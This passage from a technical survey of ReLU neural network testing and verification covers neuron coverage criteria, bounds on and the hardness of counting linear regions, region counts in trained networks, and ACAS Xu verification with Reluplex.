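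| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, largest pixel change | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, number of changed pixels | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that DeepConcolic achieves much higher coverage than DeepXplore. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the version with the linear program is less than two percentage points ahead of DeepXplore's best mode. DeepXplore also finishes in seconds, but it needs several networks for the same task, while DeepConcolic needs only one and can start from a single image.

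The percentage of adversarial examples varied widely. Tests could change each pixel of the original image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, or change at most 100 pixels.

| Criterion | MNIST, pixel change | CIFAR-10, pixel change | MNIST, pixel count | CIFAR-10, pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
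| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

The table has gaps because the global optimiser was too slow for sign-sign coverage. Some of the adversarial examples involve the smallest possible changes, with only one pixel altered or no pixel changed by more than one grey level out of 255. The rows are hard to compare because the search began with one image for neuron coverage, but for the other two criteria it began with 1,000 and covered only some of the neurons. If the percentages include those starting images, they understate how often the new tests were adversarial.

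*Testing Deep Neural Networks* evaluates sign-sign coverage more fully, on ten MNIST networks with 152 to 378 hidden neurons and at least 97% accuracy. Coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. The three networks below 90% coverage all had five hidden layers, and neuron pairs in deeper layers tended to be harder to cover.

Each linear program took between half a second and one second on a laptop. The largest network has 22,852 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, so solving one program per pair would take about four and a half hours. This is slow but feasible, unlike a search through up to 2^378 patterns. Sun and colleagues also found that keeping only the ten largest incoming weights of each neuron gave similar results with fewer pairs to test. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they replaced the linear program with a gradient search,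 which scales better but can miss solutions.

### Whether coverage tracks faults

A coverage figure is useful only if tests with higher coverage find more faults. There is little evidence of this for networks, and high neuron coverage is easy to reach without finding any faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and adds that testers can still find corner-case behaviour after coverage is complete. Sun and colleagues reached high neuron coverage with a few tests they generated, none of them adversarial.

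DeepXplore reports less extreme figures. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, though the test set for a malware detector covered 100%. Part of the difference may come from how DeepXplore defines an active neuron, since it can require the neuron's output to exceed a chosen threshold, such as 0.25. Coverage that depends so much on the network and the threshold is hard to use as a standard for adequate testing.

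DeepConcolic's results support the same conclusion. On MNIST, the two distance measures achieved almost the same neuron coverage, 97.60% and 95.91%, but one produced 13.93% adversarial examples and the other 0.53%. Sun and colleagues also did not run an ordinary adversarial attack for the same length of time, so their experiments cannot show that the checklist helped to find the adversarial examples.

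Coverage might work better for programs because a bug is often in a particular line, and a test that never executes that line cannot reveal it. In a network, a wrong label usually results from many weights together. Activating a neuron once tests it in only one activation pattern and reveals little about the errors it contributes to in others.

Harel-Canada and colleagues raised this objection in a 2020 paper, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* One reply is to make the criteria finer, as sign-sign coverage already did. *NPC* (2022) proposes covering paths of neurons that characterise the network's decision logic. Finer criteria address the complaint that full coverage is too easy to achieve, but researchers still have to show that they track faults. The debate continues in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022)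 and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), which critically reviews a proposal to measure coverage layer by layer and account for the distribution of neuron values.

A more modest use of coverage is deciding which unlabelled inputs are worth paying people to label. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes this use in its survey of 89 papers. It describes the link between coverage and errors as an underlying assumption of the field and lists the correlation between structural coverage and testing goals among the open challenges. High coverage is therefore still weak evidence that a network is reliable, eight years after DeepXplore.

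### Pruning impossible combinations

Coverage criteria save work by leaving most patterns untested. In *Effective Search Space Pruning for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Rangaya, Sng and Trinh (2024) instead try to discard impossible combinations of phases in bulk. Their method uses dynamic symbolic execution, another name for concolic testing. When a solver finds that a path is infeasible, the method uses binary search and a graph of the dependencies between variables to look for an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that contradict each other. A new tree representation of the network helps the search skip other paths that contain the same contradiction.

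In the three-neuron network, h3 cannot be on while h1 is off, whether h2 is on or off. Once the search has established this by trying pattern 011, it can rule out 001 without calling the solver. That would save one of the seven solver calls in the earlier concolic run.

The savings can be much larger in bigger networks. A contradiction between two phases rules out a quarter of all possible patterns, which is about 268 million for a network with 30 ReLUs like DeepCheck's. A contradiction between twenty phases rules out only about a thousand, so the method depends on finding small cores. Rangaya and colleagues call their experimental results promising but report no measured savings in their abstract. This pruning removes only infeasible patterns, so a complete search still has to visit every feasible one.

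## The largest number of activation patterns a network can have

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, but often only a tiny fraction of them can be feasible at once. The maximum number of feasible patterns depends on the number of inputs and on how the ReLUs are arranged in layers.

### One hidden layer

A neuron in the first hidden layer changes phase where its pre-activation is zero. This border is a straight line with two inputs, a plane with three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. In a network with one hidden layer, these hyperplanes therefore cut the input space into the activation regions.

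Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the pieces for two inputs by adding one line at a time. Without any lines, the plane is a single piece. Suppose that m lines are already there, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. A new line crosses each of them at a different place, and these m crossings divide it into m + 1 segments. Each segment cuts an existing piece in two, so the new line adds m + 1 pieces. The total for m lines is

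```
1 + (1 + 2 + ... + m) = 1 + m + m(m - 1)/2
```

A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, although 100 ReLUs have 2^100 conceivable patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The number of pieces is lower if some lines are parallel or if more than two lines cross at the same point.

The argument also works with more inputs. A new hyperplane in n dimensions is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, which the old hyperplanes cut into pieces, and each of those pieces splits one existing region. The result is a special case of a theorem that Zaslavsky proved in 1975. It says that m hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space into at most

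```
R(m) = C(m,0) + C(m,1) + ... + C(m,n)
```

pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. If the number of inputs stays fixed, R(m) grows only polynomially, roughly like m^n. But if there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, R(m) equals 2^m, and every pattern can be feasible.

### How depth multiplies the pieces

In deeper layers, a neuron's border can bend where it meets the border of an earlier neuron, and it can consist of several separate parts. The tent map shows the effect with a single input between 0 and 1:

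```
T(x) = 2*ReLU(x) - 4*ReLU(x - 1/2)
```

The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the output of a tent map also lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another tent map. Each copy needs only two ReLUs, because the next layer's weights can do the multiplication and subtraction.

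The second copy contains the neuron ReLU(T(x) − 1/2). For x below 1/2, T(x) is 2x, so the neuron turns on at x = 1/4. For x above 1/2, T(x) is 2 − 2x, so the neuron turns off at x = 3/4. Its if-statement therefore splits both paths that reach it, and T(T(x)) has four pieces, which form two tents side by side. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and give 1,024 pieces, but 20 ReLUs in one layer give at most 21, since each can add only one breakpoint.

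Half of the 20 ReLUs effectively never branch, because the first ReLU in each copy is on for all but a few isolated inputs. The other ten branch on every path, and all 2^10 combinations of their phases are feasible. So even a network with one input can have as many paths as a program with ten independent if-statements.

Telgarsky used this construction to show that depth can reduce the number of neurons a network needs, first in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) and then in a more general paper the following year. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the later result gives functions that fairly small deep networks compute exactly but that shallow networks can approximate only with exponentially many neurons.

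However, the doubling depends on the size of the weights. If the tent map is multiplied by 0.4, its output never exceeds 0.4, so the next copy's test against 1/2 always has the same result, and ten copies have only two pieces. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that L copies of a·T, with a at most 1/2, compute only a shrunken tent, a(2a)^(L−1)·T. The advantage of depth in this example disappears if one measures the size of a network by a norm of its weights instead of by the number of neurons.

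### Bounds for deep networks

A deep network with several inputs can fold each one. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) divide the ReLUs of a layer into n groups, one for each input. A group of p ReLUs computes a zigzag that maps p neighbouring intervals onto the same interval from 0 to 1. Together, the n groups map p^n boxes in the input space onto the same unit box. Corresponding points in these boxes give later layers the same input, so every cut those layers make in the unit box appears in all p^n boxes. The next layer folds the unit box again, and the last layer cuts it into as many pieces as the hyperplane formula allows.

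Pascanu and colleagues had used a similar idea a year earlier, but their general construction made only p regions per layer coincide. Write p1, p2 and so on for the width of each layer divided by n, rounded down, and let the last layer have m ReLUs. The two results say that, for suitable weights, a network with L hidden layers has at least this many regions:

```
Pascanu et al.:   p1 * p2 * ... * p(L-1) * R(m)
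Montúfar et al.:  (p1 * p2 * ... * p(L-1))^n * R(m)
```

Both need layers at least as wide as the input.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) raises the lower bound slightly, replacing each p with p + 1, if every layer is at least three times as wide as the input. It also proves an upper bound. Inside any region created by the earlier layers, the next layer's borders are flat, so the hyperplane formula limits how many pieces they can cut that region into. Multiplying the limits for all the layers already gives an upper bound for the whole network.

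Serra and colleagues tighten it by taking account of the neurons that are off. If only s neurons in a layer are on, the layer's outputs can vary in at most s dimensions. Later layers can't restore the lost dimensions, and in fewer dimensions the same number of hyperplanes makes fewer pieces. For layers of widths n1 to nL, the bound is

```
the sum of C(n1,j1) * C(n2,j2) * ... * C(nL,jL)
over all whole numbers j1, ..., jL with
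0 <= jl <= min(n, n1 - j1, ..., n(l-1) - j(l-1), nl)
```

Here is what the results give for two inputs and 100 ReLUs, arranged in five layers of 20.

| Result | Number of regions |
|---|---|
| Pascanu and colleagues, lower bound | 2.1 million |
| Montúfar and colleagues, lower bound | 21 billion |
| Serra and colleagues, lower bound | 45 billion |
| Serra and colleagues, upper bound | 418 billion |
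| All conceivable patterns | 1.3 × 10^30 |

So the maximum for this shape is between 45 billion and 418 billion. That is millions of times more than the 5,051 regions possible with one layer, but still a tiny fraction of the conceivable patterns. Depth can also raise the maximum in much smaller networks. In an example from Pascanu and colleagues with eight ReLUs and two inputs, a single layer has at most 37 regions, while two layers of four can have 44.

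Serra and colleagues find the exact maximum for networks with one input variable. If every layer has at least three ReLUs, the maximum is the product of the layer widths after adding 1 to each. Five layers of four ReLUs can therefore have 5^5 = 3,125 pieces, about three times as many as the tent maps get from 20 ReLUs.

The lower bounds show only that suitable weights exist, but those weights need not be finely tuned. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a region with positive volume survives any sufficiently small change to the weights. Nakahara, Koba and Matsushima (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, restrict all weights and biases to −1, 0 and 1, and the number of regions still grows exponentially with depth. With this restriction, their main construction, which uses ReLUs only in every second layer, needs twice the width and twice the depth to guarantee about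 as many regions as Montúfar's.

For image classifiers, the upper bound rules out very little. DeepCheck's MNIST network has 784 inputs and three layers of ten ReLUs, for which the formula of Serra and colleagues allows about 365 million regions, a third of the conceivable patterns. A single layer of 30 ReLUs with the same inputs could have all the conceivable patterns. Serra and colleagues prove more generally that when a network has at least as many inputs as ReLUs, it can have more regions with all its ReLUs in one layer than with them spread over several layers of equal width.

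The limit falls sharply when most inputs are fixed. With one symbolic pixel, DeepCheck's network has at most 11^3 = 1,331 regions, and with two it has at most 56^3 = 175,616. A search that moves between regions by changing a single pixel is therefore practical on a network this small.

The bound is also lower when the early layers are narrow. If the first layer has only one ReLU, the later layers receive a single number, and all their borders are parallel in the input space.

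### Six definitions of a region

Published counts are hard to compare because researchers do not agree on what a region is. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use. They illustrate the differences with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and six ReLUs:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(y)
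h3 = ReLU(-y)
k1 = ReLU(h2 - h1 - h3)
k2 = ReLU(h2)
k3 = ReLU(h3)
output = k1 - k2 + k3
```

The output is 0 where x is negative and y is positive, −x where 0 < x < y, and −y everywhere else. The number of regions ranges from 3 to 7:

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| 2. Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 |
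| 3. Convex region | A convex piece with one affine function, in a division into as few pieces as possible | 4 |
| 4. Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set with one affine function | 3 |
| 5. Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected set of full dimension with one affine function | 3 |
| 6. Affine region | All inputs on which the network agrees with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

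Two of the seven activation patterns occur only when y is exactly 0, one for x > 0 and the other for x ≤ 0. Symbolic execution would list them as feasible paths, but a tester drawing random real numbers would practically never hit them. Definition 2 leaves them out. Three of the remaining five regions have the output −y and together form one connected area. This area has an inward corner, so definition 3 has to divide it into two convex pieces.

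Definitions 4 to 6 can also give different counts. A closed region can include a line that runs through another region, if the affine functions of the two regions are equal along that line. Such a line may join two areas that would otherwise be separate. Stargalla and colleagues give a function with nine open connected regions, eight closed connected regions and seven affine regions.

For every network, the count stays the same or falls with each step down the table. The earlier bounds can therefore be compared, even though they use different definitions of a region. Montúfar and colleagues count closed connected regions, and a network has at least as many activation regions as closed connected regions. Serra and colleagues define a region by its activation pattern. Stargalla and colleagues note that the upper bound holds for proper activation regions, so it also holds for the counts under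 definitions 3 to 6.

In 2022, Wang published an algorithm meant to count closed connected regions by merging neighbouring activation regions that have the same affine function. Stargalla and colleagues show that this cannot work in general, because a closed connected region may include part of a line inside another activation region. With a small change, Wang's algorithm counts open connected regions instead.

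### Why counting is hard

The bounds depend only on a network's shape, but the actual number of regions also depends on its weights. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast algorithm for this would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

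The hyperplane formula does not help because it gives only the maximum, and real hyperplanes can meet in special ways. Take three inputs and the network

```
ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x3) + ReLU(x1 - x3)
```

The formula allows eight regions, but there are only six, one for each way of ordering the three numbers. The other two patterns are impossible because any input with x1 > x2 and x2 > x3 must also have x1 > x3, and the same holds with all the inequalities reversed. For larger networks of this kind, with one ReLU for each link in a graph, the number of regions equals the number of ways to put an arrow on every link without creating a cycle. Linial showed that computing this number is #P-hard.

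The proof must then ensure that all six definitions give the same number. Stargalla and colleagues choose a point that lies on none of the hyperplanes and orient the ReLUs so that all are on at that point. They show that every activation region then has full dimension and that no two regions share an affine function, so no regions merge.

Deciding whether a network has more than one region seems easier. Under definitions 1 and 2, it does whenever some neuron in the first layer has a nonzero weight. Under definitions 3 to 6, it does exactly when the function it computes is not affine. With one hidden layer this is still easy to check, because only neurons with the same hyperplane can cancel each other's breakpoints, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

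The problem becomes NP-hard with two or more hidden layers. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a ReLU that outputs a penalty of 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The clause "x1 or x2", for example, becomes ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

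Fractional inputs could cheat. No assignment satisfies all four possible clauses on two variables, for example, but the input (1/2, 1/2) reduces every penalty to zero. The network therefore adds a zigzag function Z for each variable, which is 0 at the values 0 and 1 and negative everywhere else. The output is

```
ReLU(Z(x1) + ... + Z(xn) + 1/(n+1) - all penalties)
```

If an assignment satisfies the formula, this equals 1/(n+1) at that point. If no assignment does, it is zero everywhere and the network has one region. Deciding whether any input turns the final ReLU on therefore means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. The same construction shows that it is hard to decide whether two networks with at least two hidden layers compute the same function.

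Approximate answers are no easier to compute under definitions 3 to 6. For three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues build a network in which every satisfying assignment of the formula creates 2^n regions. The network then has either one region or at least 2^n + 1, so even a very rough estimate would reveal whether the formula has a solution. For two hidden layers, they add together many copies of the earlier network, each with its own inputs, and get a somewhat weaker result. It is not known whether a fast approximation exists for one hidden layer. The proofs also do not show how hard it is to estimate the number of activation regions in deeper networks.

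Counting does not have to use much memory, though. For definitions 1 and 2, an algorithm can go through all 2^N lists of phases, check each one with linear programs and store only a running total. Affine regions are harder because the algorithm must not count the same function twice and has no room to list those it has seen. Stargalla and colleagues instead go through every affine function whose coefficients are short enough to occur in the network, and search for a proper activation region on which the network computes it. Both methods need only polynomial space but take exponential time. For convex regions, it is not clear that any algorithm always finishes.

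In practice, an algorithm doesn't need to try all 2^N lists. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, search a tree of phases layer by layer, much as Böing and colleagues did when they discarded contradictory beginnings of lists early. The running time then depends mainly on the number of feasible patterns. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions than the worst case allows.

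## The number of activation patterns in trained networks

The networks with billions of regions in the previous section have weights chosen for that purpose. Hanin and Rolnick found that networks with ordinary weights have far fewer. They proved an upper bound on the average number of regions for random weights, then counted regions during training. Their results make a complete search look much more practical for networks with a handful of inputs, but give little reason to expect the same for networks that take images as input.

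### A bound on the average

Suppose that a network has N ReLUs and n inputs, and that its weights and biases are random. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of activation regions that meet a cube in the input space, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

```
(T*N)^n / n!    if N >= n
2^N             if N <= n
```

The cube must exceed a certain minimum size, and no two connections may share a weight. The other assumptions are as follows.

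- The weights have a probability density, and so does any group of biases once all the other parameters are known. Exact coincidences between parameters therefore have probability zero.
- No neuron is too sensitive to the input. At every input and for every whole number m, the average m-th power of the length of a neuron's gradient is at most C^m, for some constant C.
- The biases are not too concentrated. The density of any k biases, given all the other parameters, is at most B^k for some constant B.

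T depends only on C and B, so the number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect C. With the usual random starting weights, C stays moderate as long as the network is much wider than it is deep. The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, because they reuse their weights, but Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result to hold for them.

### Why depth usually adds little

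With one input, the regions are intervals, and some neuron changes phase at each border. For depth to multiply the regions, a typical neuron's pre-activation must cross zero many times. A random bias shifts the pre-activation by an unpredictable amount, so the pre-activation will cross zero many times only if it repeatedly swings over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. If the slopes are moderate, each neuron changes phase only a few times per unit of length, and the number of intervals grows in proportion to N. The same is true along any line through an n-dimensional space, which suggests around N^n regions in the whole space.

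This argument does not rule out the tent maps' exponential count because their slope doubles with each copy and reaches 1,024 after ten. C would have to grow exponentially with depth, and the bound would grow with it. A network could also reach such a count with gentler slopes if every bias had exactly the right value. Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient-based training is unlikely to produce either such steep slopes or such precise biases.

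Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, calculate the average number of phase changes for random networks with one input. For wide networks with the usual starting weights, their formula gives an average of one phase change per neuron in every layer, counted over the whole input line. Depth affects only where these changes occur. If the biases have standard deviation s, half of the changes in layer l lie within s·√(l/2) of zero.

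### Counts during training

C and B aren't guaranteed to stay small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several shapes on MNIST and counted regions throughout. Because they couldn't count regions in all 784 dimensions, they counted them on planes through the origin (the all-black image) and two random training images. Like Böing and colleagues, they built up the feasible patterns layer by layer, but they checked the sign of each new pre-activation at a region's corners instead of calling a solver.

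"Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns" predicts that a network with N ReLUs has about N²/2 regions on a plane, the same as a single layer of N ReLUs. For three layers of 20 ReLUs, that is 1,800 regions, while the upper bound of Serra and colleagues is 9.4 million. The measured counts started near the prediction, fell slightly early in training and then recovered. They had changed little after 20 passes through the training data.

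Hanin and Rolnick also tried tasks where more regions should help, since recognising digits may not require many. They gave some of the MNIST images random labels, which a network can only memorise, and trained a network with three layers of 32 ReLUs. A network of this shape can have at most 33³ = 35,937 regions along a line. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number stayed near the predicted 96 and rose only slightly as the share of random labels grew.

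Networks of the same shape were then trained to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The predicted number of regions was 4,608, and training increased the actual count by at most a small factor. Changing the learning rate or the size of the starting weights made little difference. With the largest number of points, the network failed to learn at all.

A separate experiment supports the N²/2 rule. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 ReLUs to approximate a smooth function. The rule predicts about 7,800 regions. The networks had 6,717 on average, or 8,560 when training included a penalty on large weights.

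Very hard tasks can even reduce the number of regions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, listed every region of small networks within a bounded part of the input space. Networks trained on more randomly labelled points had markedly fewer regions there. In the most extreme cases, the networks often failed to form useful boundaries between the classes, so the low counts may reflect failed training more than a solution that needs few regions.

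### Few inputs and many inputs

The theorem is most useful when a network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 300 ReLUs and five inputs. For a network of this size, the formula with T = 1 gives 300^5/5!, or about 2 × 10^10 regions, compared with 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, conceivable patterns. At a thousandth of a second per region, one processor would need about eight months to check all the regions, but it could never finish searching 2^300 patterns.

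Setting T = 1 is a simplification, since the theorem does not fix T. Hanin and Rolnick argue heuristically that N^n/n! bounds the average number of regions in the whole input space, and their counts in the plane agree with this. But the bound is on an average over random networks, and a particular trained network can have more regions.

The bound is almost useless for images. A network with 784 input pixels and 60 ReLUs has fewer ReLUs than inputs, so the theorem gives only 2^60, the number of conceivable patterns. With T = 1 and 784 inputs, the first formula falls below 2^N only when the network has more than about 2,400 ReLUs, and at that size both numbers have over 700 digits.

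Counting regions in planes cannot fill this gap. A single layer of 60 ReLUs with 784 inputs has all 2^60 patterns for almost any choice of weights, but a plane can meet at most 1,831 of its regions. The count also depends on which plane is chosen. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying all the biases by a constant stretches or shrinks the arrangement of regions without changing their number. Their networks started with biases of around 0.001, so most of the regions they counted before training must have been crowded around the all-black image, far from any digit.

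Counts on lines and planes are still useful when the search stays on a line or plane, as DeepCheck's does. If its network with 30 ReLUs is typical, varying one pixel crosses at most about 30 regions, and varying two pixels crosses about 450. The worst-case limits were 1,331 and 175,616.

### Estimating the count for all inputs

*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number of patterns over the whole range of inputs without listing them. It formulates the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, so every pattern that some input can produce corresponds to a solution.

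MIPBound finds lower bounds on the number of activation patterns by adding random parity constraints, such as "an odd number of these three neurons are on". Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns. If some patterns usually remain after ten constraints, there were probably at least several hundred at the start. MIPBound repeats the experiment many times and calculates how likely each lower bound is to be correct.

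Serra and Ramalingam tested this on MNIST networks with 22 hidden ReLUs in two layers and another ten in the output layer. Their estimates, which are bounds that hold with 95% probability, had similar orders of magnitude to the exact counts. On networks with many regions, MIPBound was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting, but on networks with fewer than about 4,000 regions, exact counting was sometimes faster. Constraints on more neurons gave better estimates but took longer.

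Identifying neurons that cannot change phase also improved the upper bound, by a lot when one layer was extremely narrow. With hidden layers of 21 and 1 neurons, it closed 98.3% of the gap between the old bound and the true count, but with two layers of 11 it didn't close the gap at all. These networks have only 32 ReLUs in total, so the tests don't show whether the method would work on a modern classifier.

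### How the training method changes the count

Hanin and Rolnick conclude that the number of regions depends mainly on the number of neurons. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) show in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* that the training method can also matter. In self-supervised learning, a network trains without labels, for example by learning to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image. They compared four such methods with three that use labels by counting regions in a plane through three images from different classes.

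| Method | Uses labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
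| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

The networks for each dataset had the same main architecture, so the number of neurons cannot explain why the classifier and SimCLR differed nearly tenfold in their number of regions on Fashion-MNIST. Muthivhi and van Zyl say that self-supervised methods reach comparable accuracy with substantially fewer regions. That is a fair description of SimCLR on MNIST, but MoCo had more regions than the triplet loss on that dataset and much lower accuracy. Even the largest of these differences is far smaller than the exponential gap between typical and worst-case counts.

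Training also moves regions. Özkan and Hirsch measured phase changes between pairs of data points from a breast cancer dataset. Training reduced the changes between points of the same class and increased those between points of different classes. They cite Humayun and colleagues, who found that regions migrate late in training from the data points towards the boundary between classes. A verifier may therefore find fewer regions than the overall count suggests in a small box around a typical image, and more in a box near a class boundary. The data may also occupy only a few patterns. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which the number of occupied patterns after training was much lower than Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for a line.

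### Training for fewer or more regions

If regions are paths, then a network with fewer of them should be easier to analyse. Plate and colleagues tested this on optimisation, where a solver looks for the input that gives a trained network's best output. Their method changes the network after training:

1. If a neuron is on for at most 10% of sampled inputs, it lowers the bias until the neuron is off for all of them, and removes the neuron.
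2. If two neurons in a layer have nearly proportional outputs, it merges them.
3. If a neuron is on for at least 90% of sampled inputs, it raises the bias until the neuron is on for all of them.

It skips neurons that would need too large a shift, and adjusts the biases in the next layer to compensate for the average error. The results for the networks with five layers of 25 ReLUs show that the number of regions is a poor guide to solving time:

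| Network | Regions | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 146.5 s |
| Original, region-reduced | 5,670 | 49.3 s |
| Trained with weight penalty | 8,560 | 10.2 s |
| Weight penalty, region-reduced | 7,045 | 10.4 s |
| Weight penalty, smallest neurons pruned | 4,232 | 24.9 s |

The network with the most regions was the fastest to solve, and pruning half of its regions more than doubled the solving time. The weight penalty probably helps because it leads to more stable neurons and tighter bounds on the pre-activations, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. Giving the solver tighter bounds for the original network also cut the time to 49.3 seconds, without removing any regions.

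Region reduction helped more on harder problems. For a model of biomass gasification with eight layers of 30 ReLUs, the solver could not finish within two hours on any of the five original networks, but after region reduction it solved all five in under three minutes on average. Training with a weight penalty had a larger effect, as the solver needed only 19 seconds for the networks trained this way, even without region reduction. In a larger problem from aviation fuel production, region reduction saved 40% to 50% of the time for networks trained with the penalty, though the small errors it introduced probably made two instances unsolvable.

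None of these experiments measured verification. A proof about a reduced network also doesn't apply to the original, so the developer would have to deploy the reduced one. Plate and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues (2019), who trained networks for faster verification by directly encouraging stable neurons. The solver times above suggest that stability is a better target than the number of regions.

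Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, try to create more regions by penalising large pre-activations early in training, which moves the neurons' borders closer to the data. On toy problems with two inputs, the penalty increased the exact region count and sped up early learning. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy also rose faster early on, but final accuracy was about the same as without the penalty or slightly higher.

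Wei and colleagues did not count regions on ImageNet. They saw the same early gain in a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, which has no affine regions, so the penalty may speed up training for some reason other than increasing the number of regions.

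## ACAS Xu: checking every feasible path of a collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers precomputed the best advice for each situation, but the resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an experimental replacement made of 45 ReLU networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, so someone has to check that their advice is still safe. Each network has only five inputs, so a search through every feasible path might succeed here, even though it is hopeless for most image classifiers.

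### The networks and their safety properties

The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, and a strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

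Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out bad advice on an untested input. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties to prove. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The intruder counts as straight ahead if it is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the aircraft's heading. Similar limits apply to the other three inputs. A network violates the property if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. This condition amounts to four linear inequalities, so checking any given path for a violation takes one linear program.

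The ACAS Xu networks soon became the standard test for exact verifiers. Earlier dedicated tools had verified only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, so ACAS Xu was much harder but still feasible. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, chose them as a benchmark because many other tools had published results on them and the properties to check include both true and false ones, which originally took from seconds to days to check.

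### Reluplex: repairing before splitting

Katz and colleagues first gave the if-statements to general constraint solvers. They tested eight easy problems, each checking whether an output could reach a certain value, with a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. The optimisation solver Gurobi solved three within a second but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

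Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value that satisfies all the equations, even if some values lie outside their permitted ranges, and then corrects the out-of-range values one by one. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, the pre-activation z and the output h, and similarly lets h differ from max(0, z) before correcting the mismatch.

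Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs:

```
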